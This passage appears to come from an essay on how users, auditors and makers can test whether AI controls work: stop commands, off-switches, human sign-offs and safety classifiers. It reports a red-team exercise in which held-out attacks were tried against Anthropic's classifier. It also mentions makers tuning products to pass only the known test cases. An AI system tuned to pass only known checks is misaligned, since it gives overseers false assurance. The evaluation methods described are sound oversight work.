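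Makers who know which errors a test will include may also train their product or their users to recognise those and little else. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some of the errors and keep them secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this with Anthropic's classifier. It shared one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, and then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which is decent evidence of a real improvement.

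A harder objection is that outsiders often lack the access they need. ProPublica learned of the 1.2 seconds per claim from internal records, and much of what we know about Google's switch came out in a lawsuit. Test accounts and browser extensions can reveal a lot about what a product shows people, but little about what happens on its servers. Companies won't always volunteer to be tested, so the law probably needs to make them cooperate, for example by letting auditors choose the planted errors and see the raw results. The European airport rules already give an official authority a similar role.

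Finally, people may value a choice that doesn't improve the outcome. Fourteen of the 24 people who tried Microsoft's Plan Mode praised being able to edit the plan, though their finished workbooks were much the same either way. It's fine to offer a choice for its own sake, and the test is then whether the product does what the user chose. Firefox's AI switch passes if it removes the listed features, even if nobody is happier or more productive afterwards. But the maker has to say beforehand what the control is meant to do. A company can't advertise a safety feature and then, when it fails, defend it by saying that people enjoyed having it.

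### Who can run which test

Users can run rough versions of several of these tests, and auditors can run most of them in some form, but only the maker can run them on all of the product's users.

| Test | Users | Outside auditors | Only the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected copy | Toss a coin to decide when to use the control | Use browser extensions or cloned accounts | Put the copy in the live product |
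| Lasting effect | Recheck settings after updates | Follow test accounts for months | Measure it across all users |
| Seeded errors | Ask a colleague to plant one | Hire testers and use a safe test environment | Plant them in ordinary sessions |
| Time to stop | Time a stop on dummy files | Repeat it with many people | Measure delays on its own servers |
| Active mode | Guess the mode, then check | Question people in a simulator | Ask during ordinary use |
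| Label and logs | Request their own data | Survey users and record what an app sends | Show what its servers store |
| With and without the human | Appeal, which tests one case | Judge past cases blind, if they can get them | Assign cases at random |

The organisation that uses a system can often test sign-offs itself instead of relying on the maker. A job centre or an insurer has the case files and employs the reviewers, so it can find out whether they make a difference without the software company's permission.

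The user's version of the stop test may be the most useful of all for the effort it takes. Before giving an agent access to a real inbox, anyone can tell it to slowly rename a thousand worthless files, then send the stop command from their phone and count how many more files it renames before it stops.
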